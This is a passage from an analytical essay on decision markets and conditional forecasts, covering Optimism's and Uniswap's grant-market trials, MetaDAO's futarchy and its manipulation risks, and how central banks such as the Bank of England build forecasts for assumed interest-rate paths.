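A more serious defect is that the comparison group includes projects the council funded. When the market and the council chose the same project, it received only one grant, and the council's grant went to the next project on its list. Optimism's tables show that the council ended up funding Extra Finance, Gyroscope, Reservoir, QiDAO and Silo. The causal analysis counts all five among its 17 "untreated" projects, although each got the same 100,000 OP as the market's picks. Four of them were among the five projects just below the market's cutoff, including Silo in sixth place. If the two sets of grants arrived at about the same time, the analysis mostly compared funded projects with other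 funded projects near the cutoff, and would have shown little difference even if the grants worked well.

The cutoff may not have been so random either. A participant with 100 play tokens hesitated to sell one holding because selling it would have changed the top five, and others complained that teams could easily organise support for their own projects. A project that narrowly made the list may therefore have had a more active team than one that narrowly missed it, and an active team might attract deposits with or without a grant.

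Optimism estimated the effects of the council's regular grants that season with a rougher method. It counted only between 1% and 50% of the rise in each recipient's deposits, to allow for other incentive schemes running at the same time. The results depend heavily on the choices involved. For a project called Bedrock, Optimism counted 15% of an $8.52 million rise and divided it by a grant of 235,000 OP, which gives about $5.40 of deposits per token. A critic replied that Bedrock had received only 94,000 OP, which would raise the figure to about $13.60. Bedrock also did not receive its first tokens until 29 May, so 70 of the 84 days Optimism measured came before the grant could have had any effect.

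### The council's complaint

The council member who added up the forecasts also called the council a "poor control group". The member said the council usually studies detailed plans for spending a grant, but here it got little more than names on a spreadsheet. The member had left some voting slots blank, and thought a random choice from the list would have been a better comparison.

A council member made another complaint in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a forum thread about the next round of grants, saying that the trial had made the council do a trader's job by predicting market performance. Balancer & Beets had received a low score because it used its tokens inefficiently, but it still counted as a win for the market. Its deposits had also fallen when measured in ether, the main currency of these networks. Deposits can fall in ether while rising in dollars. If a project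 holds 10,000 ether at $2,000 each, and later holds 9,000 at $2,600, its deposits have risen from $20 million to $23.4 million even though a tenth of the ether has left.

Optimism answered that the council had full autonomy, that any change to its process was its own decision, and that it could have asked the projects for any information it wanted. The organisers had advised it to handle these applications as usual, because access to richer information was one of the differences they hoped to observe.

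The organisers' defence of the design is reasonable, but we can still learn little about how a council does at its normal work from one that voted with blank slots and without its usual information. The council also usually judges what a grant will be spent on, and the trial gave no credit for that. The suggested comparison with random selection would be easy to make after the fact, since there are only 26,334 ways to choose five projects from 22. Anyone with the deposit data could calculate the growth of every possible set and see where the market's and the council's choices rank. This would show whether either beat chance at picking high-growth projects, though it would not measure the effect of the grants.

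### Uniswap adds the missing price

The organisers had planned the trial with the Uniswap Foundation, which supports the Uniswap cryptocurrency exchange and its network, Unichain. Uniswap's version used USDC, a token worth one dollar, so forecasters could lose real money. From 7 to 11 July 2025, four lending projects (Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus) competed for a single $100,000 grant.

Its organisers described the winning rule in two ways. In *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*, Geer (2025) wrote that the project with the highest forecast deposits would win, which again rewards projects that are already large. In a review two months later, Geer (2025) wrote that each project had one price if funded and another if not, and that the grant went to the project with the biggest difference between them, and so to the one where the grant was expected to add the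 most.

Twenty-nine forecasters traded a little over $70,000, and Morpho won. In Morpho's application, Liam had estimated average deposits of $185 million with the grant and $150 million without it. If both figures were right, the $100,000 grant would raise average deposits by $35 million. Deposits averaged $207 million over the following 30 days, which Geer reports as 11.8% above expectations. That percentage matches a comparison with Morpho's own estimate of $185 million.

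A funded applicant's result tests only the estimate of how it would do with the grant. An applicant that expects to win can therefore make the grant look more valuable by understating how well it would do without it. Traders have little reason to correct that estimate if they expect the market to refund their bets on it.

Morpho had other money to spend. Its application mentions an approved $500,000 rewards package for the same network, and Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, lists a separate $250,000 grant from the foundation to attract lenders and borrowers. Walsh puts Morpho's deposits on Unichain at $141 million in September. That number may not be comparable with the contest's measure, which included money that users had borrowed, according to Uniswap Foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category*.

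Geer calls the trial a proof of concept, but says future markets must be simpler and better protected against insiders. The foundation had scheduled a second round for mid-August, with two grants of $400,000, but Geer's review of 10 September describes only the first round. At Optimism, organisers proposed another round for the following season but withdrew it because they couldn't work out the details before the vote. Optimism's *S8 Governance Fund Missions* leaves open whether a second trial makes sense, and says the Optimism Foundation would pay for one from its own budget.

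### Ten old decisions and no market

*Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) examines organisations whose members use tokens to vote on research funding. For each of ten past proposals from one of them, VitaDAO, the researchers estimated how it would have turned out if it had passed and if it had failed. In all ten cases, the members had voted for the option with the better estimate.

The researchers wrote both estimates themselves, without any trading, years after some of the votes and already knowing the results. They used what had happened for the "pass" estimate and a cautious guess based on the situation before the vote for the "fail" estimate. For example, VitaDAO raised $4 million when it issued 10% more of its tokens, and the researchers assumed that it would have raised $0.5 million otherwise. When members voted, with 51.6% in favor, to fund a new drug company, the researchers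 scored the company's launch as 1 and its absence as 0.

This method's results were almost bound to match the voters' decisions, because "pass" results could be observed only for proposals that passed, and almost any funded project achieves more than a baseline of nothing. A bad investment that produced one small company would still score 1 against 0. To test the method, the researchers would need to include proposals that members rejected, with estimates of what those would have achieved.

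The researchers raised and lowered the "fail" estimates by 20%, and the answers stayed the same. But in two of the four cases they describe in detail, the "fail" estimate was zero, so the change had no effect on it. They acknowledge that knowing the outcomes may have biased them, and call the exercise a stylised approximation that cannot validate decisions made by markets.

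## Organisations governed by the price of their own token

An organisation that governs itself through MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, adopts a proposal if traders think its token would be worth more with the proposal than without it. Nobody has to count anything to get this measure, whereas Optimism judged its grants by deposits that had to be counted 84 days later. Many of the organisations using MetaDAO are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which hold money in common and usually let the owners of a token vote on how to spend it. MetaDAO's founders, Kollan House and a developer who calls himself Proph3t, replaced the vote with trading in November 2023. Traders price the token both for adopting and for rejecting a proposal, as Hanson intended, and the result is normally binding.

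### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an organisation for $60,000 to build a feature. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*, anyone can write such a proposal, and it goes live once holders have staked enough tokens on it (by default between 200,000 and 1.5 million). The stake only keeps out spam, and holders risk nothing by staking. The organisation then moves half of its trading pool into two new markets, "pass" and "fail". The organisation can run only one proposal at a time.

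Traders deposit dollars (in the form of USDC) and tokens in a vault, which splits each dollar into a pass-dollar and a fail-dollar, and each token into a pass-token and a fail-token. Pass-tokens trade for pass-dollars in one market, and fail-tokens trade for fail-dollars in another. If the proposal passes, the pass versions turn back into ordinary dollars and tokens and the vault destroys the fail versions. If it fails, the reverse happens. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review*, an audit of MetaDAO's code, follows one trader through this process.

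Say a trader deposits $1,000 and 1,000 tokens while both markets price the token at $1.02. The trader thinks the feature would make the token worth $1.10, and that it is worth only $1.00 without it. So the trader buys 500 pass-tokens and sells 500 fail-tokens. Ignoring the small price changes that these trades cause, the results are:

| | Proposal passes | Proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens held | 1,500 | 500 |
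| Dollars held | 490 | 1,510 |
| Total value if the trader is right | $2,140 | $2,010 |
| Total value without trading | $2,100 | $2,000 |

If the proposal fails, the purchase in the pass market has no effect, like a refunded bet. Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy* misleadingly describes the losers' bets as going to zero. The trader loses nothing when one half of each pair is destroyed, because the other half is worth the whole deposit.

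Trading lasts three days. The platform then compares the two markets' average prices over that period, and limits how far the average can move at each update. Even without this limit, doubling the pass price for the last ten minutes would raise its average by only about 0.2%. To raise it by 3%, a manipulator would have to hold the doubled price for more than two hours while other traders sold to them.

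A proposal from outside the team passes only if the average pass price is at least 3% above the fail price. A proposal from the team passes unless the average pass price is more than 3% below the fail price. MetaDAO is still adjusting these settings, and each organisation can choose its own. Under the defaults, an outsider's plan that would add $200,000 to the value of a $10 million organisation fails, because it adds only 2%. A team's plan that traders expect to lower the price by 2.9% passes, and ten such plans in a row would lower the price by about a quarter.

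### The price as the measure of success

"The goal of the DAO is to make number go up," Proph3t told CoinDesk (*The Goal Is Number Go Up*, 2024). Alea Research points out that this goal settles the "vote on values" half of futarchy in advance and leaves only the betting. Hanson's version needs representatives to define national welfare and officials to measure it years later. Here, traders end up with tokens they can sell at the market price, and nobody has to decide what counts, whereas Optimism had to rule on Rocket Pool's deposits.

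A token's price can rise without the organisation doing better. In September 2026 Sanctum, a Solana project, asked traders whether to destroy 259 million tokens from its reserve, about a quarter of the total supply. The proposal passed. If buyers had been valuing each token as a one-billionth share of Sanctum, destroying that many would raise the price by 35% without increasing Sanctum's earnings. If they had been ignoring the reserve, the price would not change. The price also doesn't directly reflect effects on people who hold no tokens. Jito, another Solana project, used a market to decide on a "fee switch", and a market of that kind counts the cost to customers only if it eventually lowers the token's price.

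The price also determines the founders' pay. According to Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*, they will receive 2% of the token supply for every $1 billion that MetaDAO's market value rises, up to 10% at $5 billion. The market approved this arrangement, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on advisers' pay suggests a problem with it. An adviser's reward should rise in a straight line with the result, and the founders' pay rises faster than the market value. A plan certain to add $2 billion would bring them 4% of the tokens, worth about $80 million. A gamble with an even chance of adding $4 billion or nothing would bring them either 8%, worth about $320 million, or nothing, for an average of $160 million. Holders would gain the same on average from either, so they have to rely on traders to notice when the founders prefer a gamble because it pays them more.

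### How much these markets control

When CoinDesk visited a shared house in Salt Lake City in February 2024, some developers there were obsessed with MetaDAO, whose token, META, had risen from $50 to over $1,000 in a few days. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* later put total trading in the platform's decision markets since May 2024 at $2.26 million. By late 2026, MetaDAO's own documents listed 96 decided proposals from 14 organisations, an average of about seven each.

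The 22 organisations in Galaxy's count probably include some that use other platforms. Their $50.5 million averages $2.3 million each, about the size of a small company's budget. Some are much smaller. Blockworks' *ordr.trade Token Transparency Filing* describes an exchange with a budget of $150,000 from its token sale. The exchange's markets determine everything from technical settings to the use of the treasury, and it has no plans to change this.

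Participation is uneven. Sanctum attracted 1,648 traders over its first four proposals, more than the number of people who voted in either of two much better-known DAOs in 2024. Galaxy cautions, however, that people may have joined in the hope of free tokens.

Several proposals have tested whether traders will stop a bad deal. In one early case, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of META from the organisation below the market price. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports that he spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal passed, and that it still failed. The site presents this as evidence that futarchy resists manipulation, but it is weaker evidence than the sum suggests. Hawkins got back whatever he spent in the pass market when the proposal failed, so he could have lost money only on his trades in the fail market.

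In a case reported in August 2026, somebody staked enough tokens to submit a proposal that would have drained about $1.5 million from the treasury of Umbra, a project that had raised money through MetaDAO. Traders rejected it, but the news site Crypto Briefing noted that the margin wasn't enormous.

Two months earlier, traders had approved a proposal to close a project called Zinc and pay its holders $0.15 a token. Markets like these are most reliable on such questions. A pass-token was worth about 15 cents because its holder would soon receive that amount, so traders did not have to predict the effects of the decision. They only had to judge whether a token would be worth less than that if the project continued.

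### Approval as a sign of good health

Most proposals have less predictable effects. The essay that introduced the bronze bull argues that markets like MetaDAO's will favour proposals whose approval suggests that an organisation is healthy, whether or not they help it. An equally important error is that a helpful proposal may fail because approving it would look like an admission of trouble.

Suppose an organisation's token will be worth $1.50 if its business is sound and $0.50 if it is failing, and traders think the two are equally likely. Someone proposes an emergency savings plan that would add 5 cents to the token either way. Traders expect the market to approve such a plan in 30% of cases when the business is sound and in 70% when it is failing. Then:

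- The business is sound in 30% of the cases where the plan passes, so a pass-token is worth 0.3 × 1.55 + 0.7 × 0.55, or $0.85.
- It is sound in 70% of the cases where the plan fails, so a fail-token is worth 0.7 × 1.50 + 0.3 × 0.50, or $1.20.

The plan appears to cost holders 35 cents a token, so the organisation rejects it. As with the fired chief, a much weaker link would also make the plan look harmful, even if traders expected approval in 47% of the sound cases and 53% of the failing ones.

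As with the bull, a trader with enough money could break the pattern. The trader would buy pass-tokens until the plan was sure to pass, because the tokens would then be worth $1.05 on average. Few people would do this for a small gain when they might be wrong about the business.

The essay also gives a reason why informed traders might want such beliefs to last. A trader who has learned that the business is failing doesn't know whether the proposal will pass, and so must split the money between the two markets, and the half in the market that ends in refunds earns nothing. If everyone expects failing businesses to approve savings plans, the trader can put all the money into the pass market. This argument doesn't fit MetaDAO well, because its vault turns each dollar into a pass-dollar and a fail-dollar, which lets a trader use the same deposit in both markets.

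MetaDAO lets the market decide, as Hanson recommends, but it averages prices over three days. News that arrives on the third day can sway the result after two days of prices have gone into the average. A shorter window would reduce this but would also make the price cheaper to manipulate.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that a futarchy could randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that it would otherwise have accepted. This would do little for the savings plan. The fail price would drop only from $1.20 to about $1.18, because random rejections would be a small part of all rejections, and the pass price wouldn't change. A reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random decisions alone. That would give unbiased prices, but the bronze bull essay objects that if bets count only 1% of the time, a company seeking a contract could bid its own price up at almost no risk while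 officials went on reading the price. Scaling up the payouts, as in the replication market, would restore the risk, but someone would have to fund them. Hanson says he wants to run laboratory experiments, since theory can only go so far. (He has an interest in the outcome. MetaDAO's market agreed in 2025 to pay him 0.1% of the token supply for his advice.)

The essay concedes that token markets may be a special case, because a token's value depends largely on how buyers feel about it. If approving a showy project makes people confident enough to bid up the token, the price rise is a real effect of the approval. That is a reason for holders who plan to sell soon to accept the market's choice, but not for anyone who needs the business to survive.

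### Pushing the price

A trader may also manipulate the price. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that attempts to do this tend to make a market more accurate. Someone who pays too much for a contract offers the seller a profit. Traders who expect manipulation therefore have more reason to research the contract's true value, and the extra research can more than make up for the distortion.

Laboratory evidence for his view is mixed. In an experiment that Hanson published with two colleagues in 2006, the experimenters paid some traders to push the price up, but prices stayed as accurate as before because the other traders allowed for it. However, Cary Deck and colleagues reported in 2013 that well-funded manipulators could ruin a market's forecasts and mislead people who relied on them.

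Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation outside the laboratory, on 817 markets on Manifold, the site where traders had bet on the two coins. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points by buying "yes" shares, lower it by five by buying "no" shares, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, about 600,000 observations in all, and checked them again after 60 days.

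Sixty days later, the researchers' "yes" bets were still keeping prices higher than they would otherwise have been, and their "no" bets were keeping them lower. Other traders had undone part of the change, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders, more trading or a matching market on another site to compare against. Manifold's users mostly trade for reputation and for winnings they can give to charity, but a follow-up in markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results.

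This is a long time compared with earlier findings. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that bettors who see many similar races roughly agree on what the odds should be, which makes a wrong price easier to spot. Laboratory traders also usually bet on something simple, such as the number of balls in an urn. On Manifold, traders disagreed about uncertain events, and some probably took the new price as a sign that somebody had relevant information. The researchers also think that a five-point change lasted because the new price still looked plausible, and that much larger changes might not last.

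The experiment doesn't refute Hanson's argument that expecting manipulators attracts better-informed traders, because nobody on Manifold knew there were any. It does suggest that a three-day trading period is short, since prices on Manifold took a week or more to correct. Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once in each market, whereas someone with a proposal at stake can keep buying.

A market with less money in it is also easier to move. Neodyme describes MetaDAO's trading pool as a constant-product market maker, which keeps the number of tokens it holds times the number of dollars it holds the same after every trade. (Manifold uses the same kind of rule.) If the pool holds *D* dollars, raising the price by 3% costs *D* × (√1.03 − 1), or about 1.5% of *D*. In a small market where *D* is $15,000, that's about $223. Someone who sold tokens to bring the price back down would earn only about $3, and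 only if the proposal passed. Few people would research a proposal for that, so a small organisation depends on holders who care about the result for other reasons.

### Proposals written to pass

Manipulation is even more attractive to someone who also writes the proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post, argues that a proposer can profit from the link between price and decision. If a proposal fails, the proposer's trades in the pass market are undone, and the attempt costs little more than the cost of submitting it. If it passes, the proposer collects the benefit. The attempt is therefore profitable whenever that benefit exceeds what the proposer loses by overpaying for pass-tokens.

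Other traders can raise that loss by selling pass-tokens to the proposer, but a seller gives up the token for dollars if the proposal passes. A holder who expects the proposal to do only slight damage may prefer to keep the token. People who own no tokens could help if they were allowed to bet against a proposal, but they would be risking their own money with less knowledge than the proposer. The proposer can make this worse by leaving out details, so that sceptics fear betting against a good plan that is just vaguely described. Decision selection bias can also favour a proposal whose most important detail becomes known only during the trading period, because the proposal will mostly pass when the news is good.

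In the post's most troubling case, the prices are correct. Suppose a supplier demands far too much money and credibly threatens to damage the organisation if it refuses. Traders rightly conclude that the token would be worth more if the organisation paid, and the proposal passes. An organisation known to refuse such demands would rarely receive them, but one that always follows the higher price can't commit to refusing. A council that compares forecasts for each option has the same weakness unless it is willing to reject the option with the better forecast on principle.

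A sceptic replied under the post that traders would punish such proposals more severely than the arithmetic implies. For example, someone had asked Kleros, a blockchain organisation, for a job at above-market pay. Hiring the person might cost 1 or 2% of the organisation's value, but the sceptic would sell the token at a discount of 5 to 10% if the proposal passed, because approval would show that Kleros let people extract money from it. The post's author answered that this protection is a form of selection bias. The sceptic would be selling partly because of what approval reveals about Kleros, not only because of what it causes, so a market that removed the bias would lose much of the protection. Many holders also value their tokens well above the market price and wouldn't sell even at that discount. It remains unclear how common successful attacks would be, though the market rejected the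 proposals in the Hawkins and Umbra cases, which slightly favours the sceptic.

The post proposes several partial remedies, including enforceable contracts, markets open to people who hold no tokens, and random decisions. It concludes that, for now, preventing some attacks also requires human reviewers, who would reject vague proposals and threats before trading began.

People already make many of the decisions in these organisations, despite how the organisations describe themselves. MetaDAO's entry at Blockworks calls it "algorithmically managed", with all decision-making power flowing through its markets. But MetaDAO's team selects which projects can launch on its main platform and can overrule the markets in extreme cases while the system is in beta. It also has a security council that checks changes to the code. Backable, its fundraising site for unvetted projects, removed one project's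 sale in late 2026 and stopped calling itself "permissionless". Each team also spends a monthly budget without market approval and needs a proposal only for larger sums.

MetaDAO says it expects to give up its power to overrule the markets over time. Reviewers of the kind the post recommends would be harder to remove, because they could block the proposal to replace them.

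## Central banks' forecasts for a given path of interest rates

Central banks were publishing their staff's forecasts of what would follow from a policy long before MetaDAO's traders made theirs. Every quarter the Bank of England forecasts UK inflation, growth and unemployment for the next three years. The forecast assumes a particular path for Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank sets, but the Bank doesn't claim the rate will follow that path.

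Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed this practice at the Bank's invitation. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) calls a forecast unconditional if it predicts what is likely to happen given everything the forecaster knows. A conditional forecast may rest on assumptions that the forecaster doesn't believe. The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee has a target of 2% inflation, and it has to act on a forecast because interest rates take a long time to affect prices. In principle it could compare forecasts for each possible path of interest rates, as the flood council did for its two schemes, but the published forecast has used one main path and one for comparison, and the Committee didn't choose either path on its merits.

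### Which path to assume

When it forecasts, a central bank can assume that its interest rate will stay where it is, follow the path financial markets expect, or follow the path the bank itself intends.

A constant interest rate is the easiest assumption to explain, and it seems to show what will happen if the bank does nothing. Over three years, though, it can produce forecasts that nobody believes. Suppose that a rate of 4% keeps inflation steady at 2%, so that the real rate (the interest rate minus inflation) is 2%. Each percentage point by which the real rate falls below 2% adds half a point to inflation the following year. If inflation starts at 3% and the bank holds its rate at 4%, inflation will be 3.5% after one year, 4.25% after two and about 5.4% after three. Rising inflation lowers the real rate, which pushes inflation up further. The bank would raise its rate long before inflation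 reached 5.4%, so the forecast is a poor prediction, though a reasonable warning of what would happen if the bank didn't act.

Assuming a constant interest rate also conflicts with the rest of the forecast, because mortgage rates, share prices and the exchange rate all depend on what traders expect the bank to do. A forecaster who takes those prices from the markets and holds Bank Rate constant is assuming two different paths for interest rates. Central banks have largely replaced constant-rate forecasts with the alternatives, though the Bank of England still published one beside its main forecast at the time of Bernanke's review.

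The Bank's main forecast uses the path that markets expect, which staff take from prices over a 15-day window. This fits better with the other market prices, but it means that the Committee does not choose the path and may think it is wrong. For example, markets might expect Bank Rate to stay at 5% for three years, and the forecast for that path might show inflation falling to 1.4%. A careful reader would conclude that the Committee expects to cut rates sooner than markets do, but a hasty reader would conclude that the Bank expects to miss its target.

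The Committee can also use its own judgement to adjust the forecast, but Bernanke warns against doing this to offset the effects of a rate path it disagrees with. In the example, the Committee might expect to cut rates and so expect inflation of 2%. If it raised the published forecast from 1.4% to 2% to match, readers would see inflation on target with rates at 5% and take this as support for a path that the Committee rejects.

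Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how a central bank can base its projections on how it intends to set short-term rates. Several of the banks that Bernanke compared with the Bank of England publish their own forecasts of the policy rate. These forecasts are close to unconditional, because the bank forecasts both its own decisions and the economy. Readers see a forecast only for the chosen path of rates, unless the bank also publishes forecasts for the paths it rejected. A committee whose members often vote differently on this month's rate would also have to agree on three years of future rates, or find a way to combine their individual views. Bernanke thought that publishing a rate forecast would be a "highly consequential" change for the Bank of England and left it for the Bank to consider later.

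### What a high rate is a sign of

A forecast for a given path of interest rates depends on why rates follow that path. Central banks raise rates when the economy is overheating, so high rates and high inflation have tended to occur together. Someone who learns only that rates will be high next year should therefore expect an overheated economy.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the answer. Suppose the interest rate changes unexpectedly for two independent reasons. Sometimes demand surges and the bank raises the rate in response. Sometimes the bank sets a higher rate than it usually would in the circumstances, which economists call a monetary policy shock. When a demand surge leads to a one-point rise in the rate, inflation ends up half a point higher, because the bank only partly offsets the surge. When a policy shock raises the rate by one point, inflation ends up half a point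 lower.

Demand accounts for 80% of the variation in the rate, and policy shocks account for the other 20%. If both kinds of shock follow a normal distribution, the best guess about an unexplained one-point rise is that demand caused 0.8 of it and policy 0.2. The forecast change in inflation is then

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3 points.

This is the observational answer, but a committee needs the interventional one, which is −0.5. If it used the observational forecast, it would think that raising rates causes inflation.

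The same thing happens in real models, where economists call it the price puzzle. *Decision synthesis in monetary policy* (2024) explains that a forecast for a rising policy rate may show inflation rising too, because the shocks behind it mix demand, supply and monetary policy. The demand surge raises both interest rates and inflation, which distorts the forecast just as the hostile board distorted the market's forecast for the fired chief executive. The paper's remedy is to assume that only policy shocks move the rate.

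### One rate path and two forecasts

*Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018; journal version 2021) uses the same model to address both questions. The model is a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each of several economic variables from the recent values of all of them. A structural version (SVAR) adds assumptions used to attribute the model's forecast errors to causes such as demand, supply and monetary policy.

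Their example starts at the end of 2019, when the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the federal funds rate, was between 1.5% and 1.75%. They considered a hypothetical cut to 1%, held for two years. Forecast output and inflation were below the baseline when they conditioned only on this path, but above it when they required policy shocks to produce the path. They interpret the first forecast as showing the circumstances that would most probably lead the Fed to keep rates that low, namely weak growth and low inflation, rather than the effect of choosing to do so.

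An earlier version of the work, *Structural Scenario Analysis and Stress Testing with Vector Autoregressions* (2017), includes a clearer example with high rates and one with rates at zero.

| Assumed path of the federal funds rate | Conditioning only on the path | Policy shocks produce the path |
|---|---|---|
| Rises half a point a quarter to 5.25% | Output booms and inflation rises quickly | Output slows and inflation ends below 1% |
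| Stays at zero for two years | Inflation about half a point below baseline | Output and inflation slightly above baseline |

The calculation starts from a baseline forecast with no unusual shocks. Many combinations of future shocks could move the rate from its baseline to the assumed path, and the method picks the one that departs least from normal. If every kind of shock can vary, the method moves the rate mostly through demand shocks, because they explain most of the unexpected movement in the rate at horizons beyond a year. In a structural scenario, demand and supply shocks keep their usual distributions, and only policy shocks are used to move the rate to the assumed path. Moving the rate to 5.25% this way takes a long run of contractionary policy shocks, which substantially reduce output and inflation.

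Nobody can observe a policy shock, so the researchers had to define one. In the later version, the shock must raise the federal funds rate and lower output and inflation immediately, with no permanent effect on output. It must also be the largest cause of the unexpected jump in rates in the last quarter of 1979, when the Fed under Paul Volcker moved sharply against inflation. The researchers also capped the shock's effect on output, to exclude models in which a tiny rate change causes a huge slump.

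These definitions partly determine the result. If a model assumes that tighter policy lowers inflation at once, it will usually forecast lower inflation after a tightening, so the contrast in the table is weak evidence about the direction of the effect. The data have more influence on the effect's size and duration. The forecast that simply conditions on the path needs no such assumptions, because it uses only correlations in past data. In the 2017 version, the margins of uncertainty are also much wider around the structural scenario, because that scenario includes uncertainty about how strongly policy works.

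The public faces the same ambiguity when a central bank announces a path. If the Fed says that it expects to keep rates low for years, people may hear a prediction of a weak economy or a promise of support. Economists call the prediction Delphic, after the oracle, and the promise Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. In September 2012 the Fed announced that it expected to keep rates very low until mid-2015. According to the minutes, it chose new wording to make clear that it meant to support the recovery and was not predicting continued weakness. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues built a purely Delphic version of their cut to 1%, in which policy shocks play no part, and the forecasts for output and inflation were lower still.

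The reason behind an assumed path also matters for variables other than interest rates. The 2017 paper took a mild recession from the Fed's stress tests for banks, with unemployment rising to 7.4%, and varied only the cause. Bank profitability fell slightly when a non-financial shock caused the recession, and much further when a financial shock did. A regulator who asked only what a recession of that size would do to banks would get an answer between the two, depending on which causes had been common in the past.

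### Staying close to past practice

Separating policy shocks from the rest doesn't help if the policy changes how people behave. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection in 1976, and it became known as the Lucas critique. Statistical relations in an economy reflect what people expected when the data were collected, including what they expected of the central bank. If the bank starts to act differently, people revise their expectations and the old relations no longer hold.

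Suppose, for example, that over thirty years workers asked for only 0.3 points more in pay whenever inflation rose by a point, because the bank always raised rates and inflation soon fell. An economist estimates this figure from the record and uses it to forecast what will happen if the bank holds its rate at zero for ten years, whatever inflation does. The forecast will show modest inflation. But workers who hear that the bank has given up fighting inflation will ask for a full point more, and the 0.3 estimate will no longer apply.

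In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) tried to work out how far a bank can depart from its usual policy before its conditional forecasts become unreliable. They call an intervention modest if it doesn't significantly shift people's beliefs about how the bank makes policy. Their test compares the effects of the policy shocks that an intervention needs with normal past variation. If the effects are improbably large, the forecast is unreliable.

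A simplified version of the test uses only the interest rate. Suppose the bank's quarterly policy shocks have had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Two shocks of +0.25 in a row add up to half a point, which is 1.4 standard deviations for a two-quarter total. A total at least that large, in either direction, occurs about one time in six, so the public would hardly notice. Eight such shocks in a row add up to two points, or 2.8 standard deviations for an eight-quarter total. A total that large occurs about one time in 200. Although each shock is ordinary, people who see eight in the same direction will start to think that the bank has changed its policy.

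Leeper and Zha found that many of the interventions that the Fed routinely considers are modest, and that a well-identified linear model can forecast their effects reliably. They also found that modest interventions can still shift the outlook by economically meaningful amounts. This is a useful defence of everyday forecasting at central banks. It offers much less help with a sharp break from past practice, such as a new inflation target or a long promise of zero rates, where decision-makers may most want advice. (The same limit applies when people ask AI systems about policies with no precedent.)

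Antolin-Diaz and colleagues built on this idea with a plausibility score that compares a scenario's shocks with a biased coin. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a fair coin and means that the scenario requires nothing unusual, while a score near 1 corresponds to a coin that nearly always lands the same way. The cut to 1% scored 0.83, which they call unlikely but not completely implausible. In the 2017 version, the Fed's own projected path from December 2015 scored 0.70 when they allowed the usual uncertainty about the rate, and 1 when they required the rate to follow the path exactly. The exact requirement assumes that the Fed would keep to its announced path whatever happened to the economy, which no central bank in the data has done.

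Forecasts also depend on whether the public knows the path in advance. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues asked what would have happened if the Fed had delayed its 2004 rate rises by a year. Their model and a standard theoretical model produced similar results when each quarter's delay came as a surprise. The results differed more when people learned of the delay beforehand, because announcements have implausibly large effects in theoretical models of this type.

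*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) forecasts the effects of an announced interest-rate path using a method in which the path surprises people only once, on the day it is announced. The paper does not establish when these forecasts would match the results of a full model of how people respond, a question that remains open more than twenty years after Leeper and Zha. It therefore presents them only as conditional forecasts within its statistical model.

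### When the forecast always equals the target

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) shows why a central bank will fail if it relies entirely on private forecasts instead of building its own models, adjusting its interest rate until forecasters expect 2% inflation.

The following version strips the argument down to simple arithmetic. Let *s* be the number of points by which inflation would exceed the target next year if the bank left its rate alone. Private forecasters know *s*, but the bank doesn't. Each point that the bank adds to its rate lowers next year's inflation by one point. The bank adds *k* points for every point by which the private forecast exceeds the target. Call that excess *f*. The forecasters know how the bank will react and allow for it, so

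*f* = *s* − *k* × *f*, which gives *f* = *s* / (1 + *k*).

If inflation would exceed the target by one point without any action, the results are:

| Strength of the bank's response, *k* | Forecast excess over the target | Rise in the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| 4 | 0.20 points | 0.80 points |
| 9 | 0.10 points | 0.90 points |
| 99 | 0.01 points | 0.99 points |

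Stronger responses bring inflation closer to the target, but they also shrink the forecast excess that the bank responds to. A bank that knows *k* can still recover *s* by multiplying the forecast excess by 1 + *k*, provided the forecast is exact. If *k* is 99 and *s* is one point, the forecast excess is only 0.01 points, and a survey average rounded to the nearest tenth of a point will be exactly on target. The bank will then do nothing, and inflation will exceed the target by a full point.

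Suppose the bank offsets every deviation completely, so that the forecast always equals the target. The forecast is then 2% whatever *s* is, and the bank can't learn from it how much to raise its rate. But if the bank leaves the rate alone, forecasters who know *s* will no longer forecast 2%, so no forecast is consistent with both what the forecasters know and how the bank behaves. In the paper's terms, strict targeting of forecasts is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, and policies close to it are likely to have undesirable properties. Other rules that respond to forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy, which means that more than one set of expectations could sustain itself. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit structural model of the economy.

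A conditional forecast avoids part of this problem. If the bank asks forecasters what inflation would be with its rate unchanged, their honest answer is *s*, however strongly the bank responds. This is an argument for the constant-rate question, at least over a short horizon. Once the bank raises its rate, though, nobody can check that forecast, because it describes an option the bank rejected. A forecast that allows for the bank's response can be checked against actual inflation, but it may contain almost no information.

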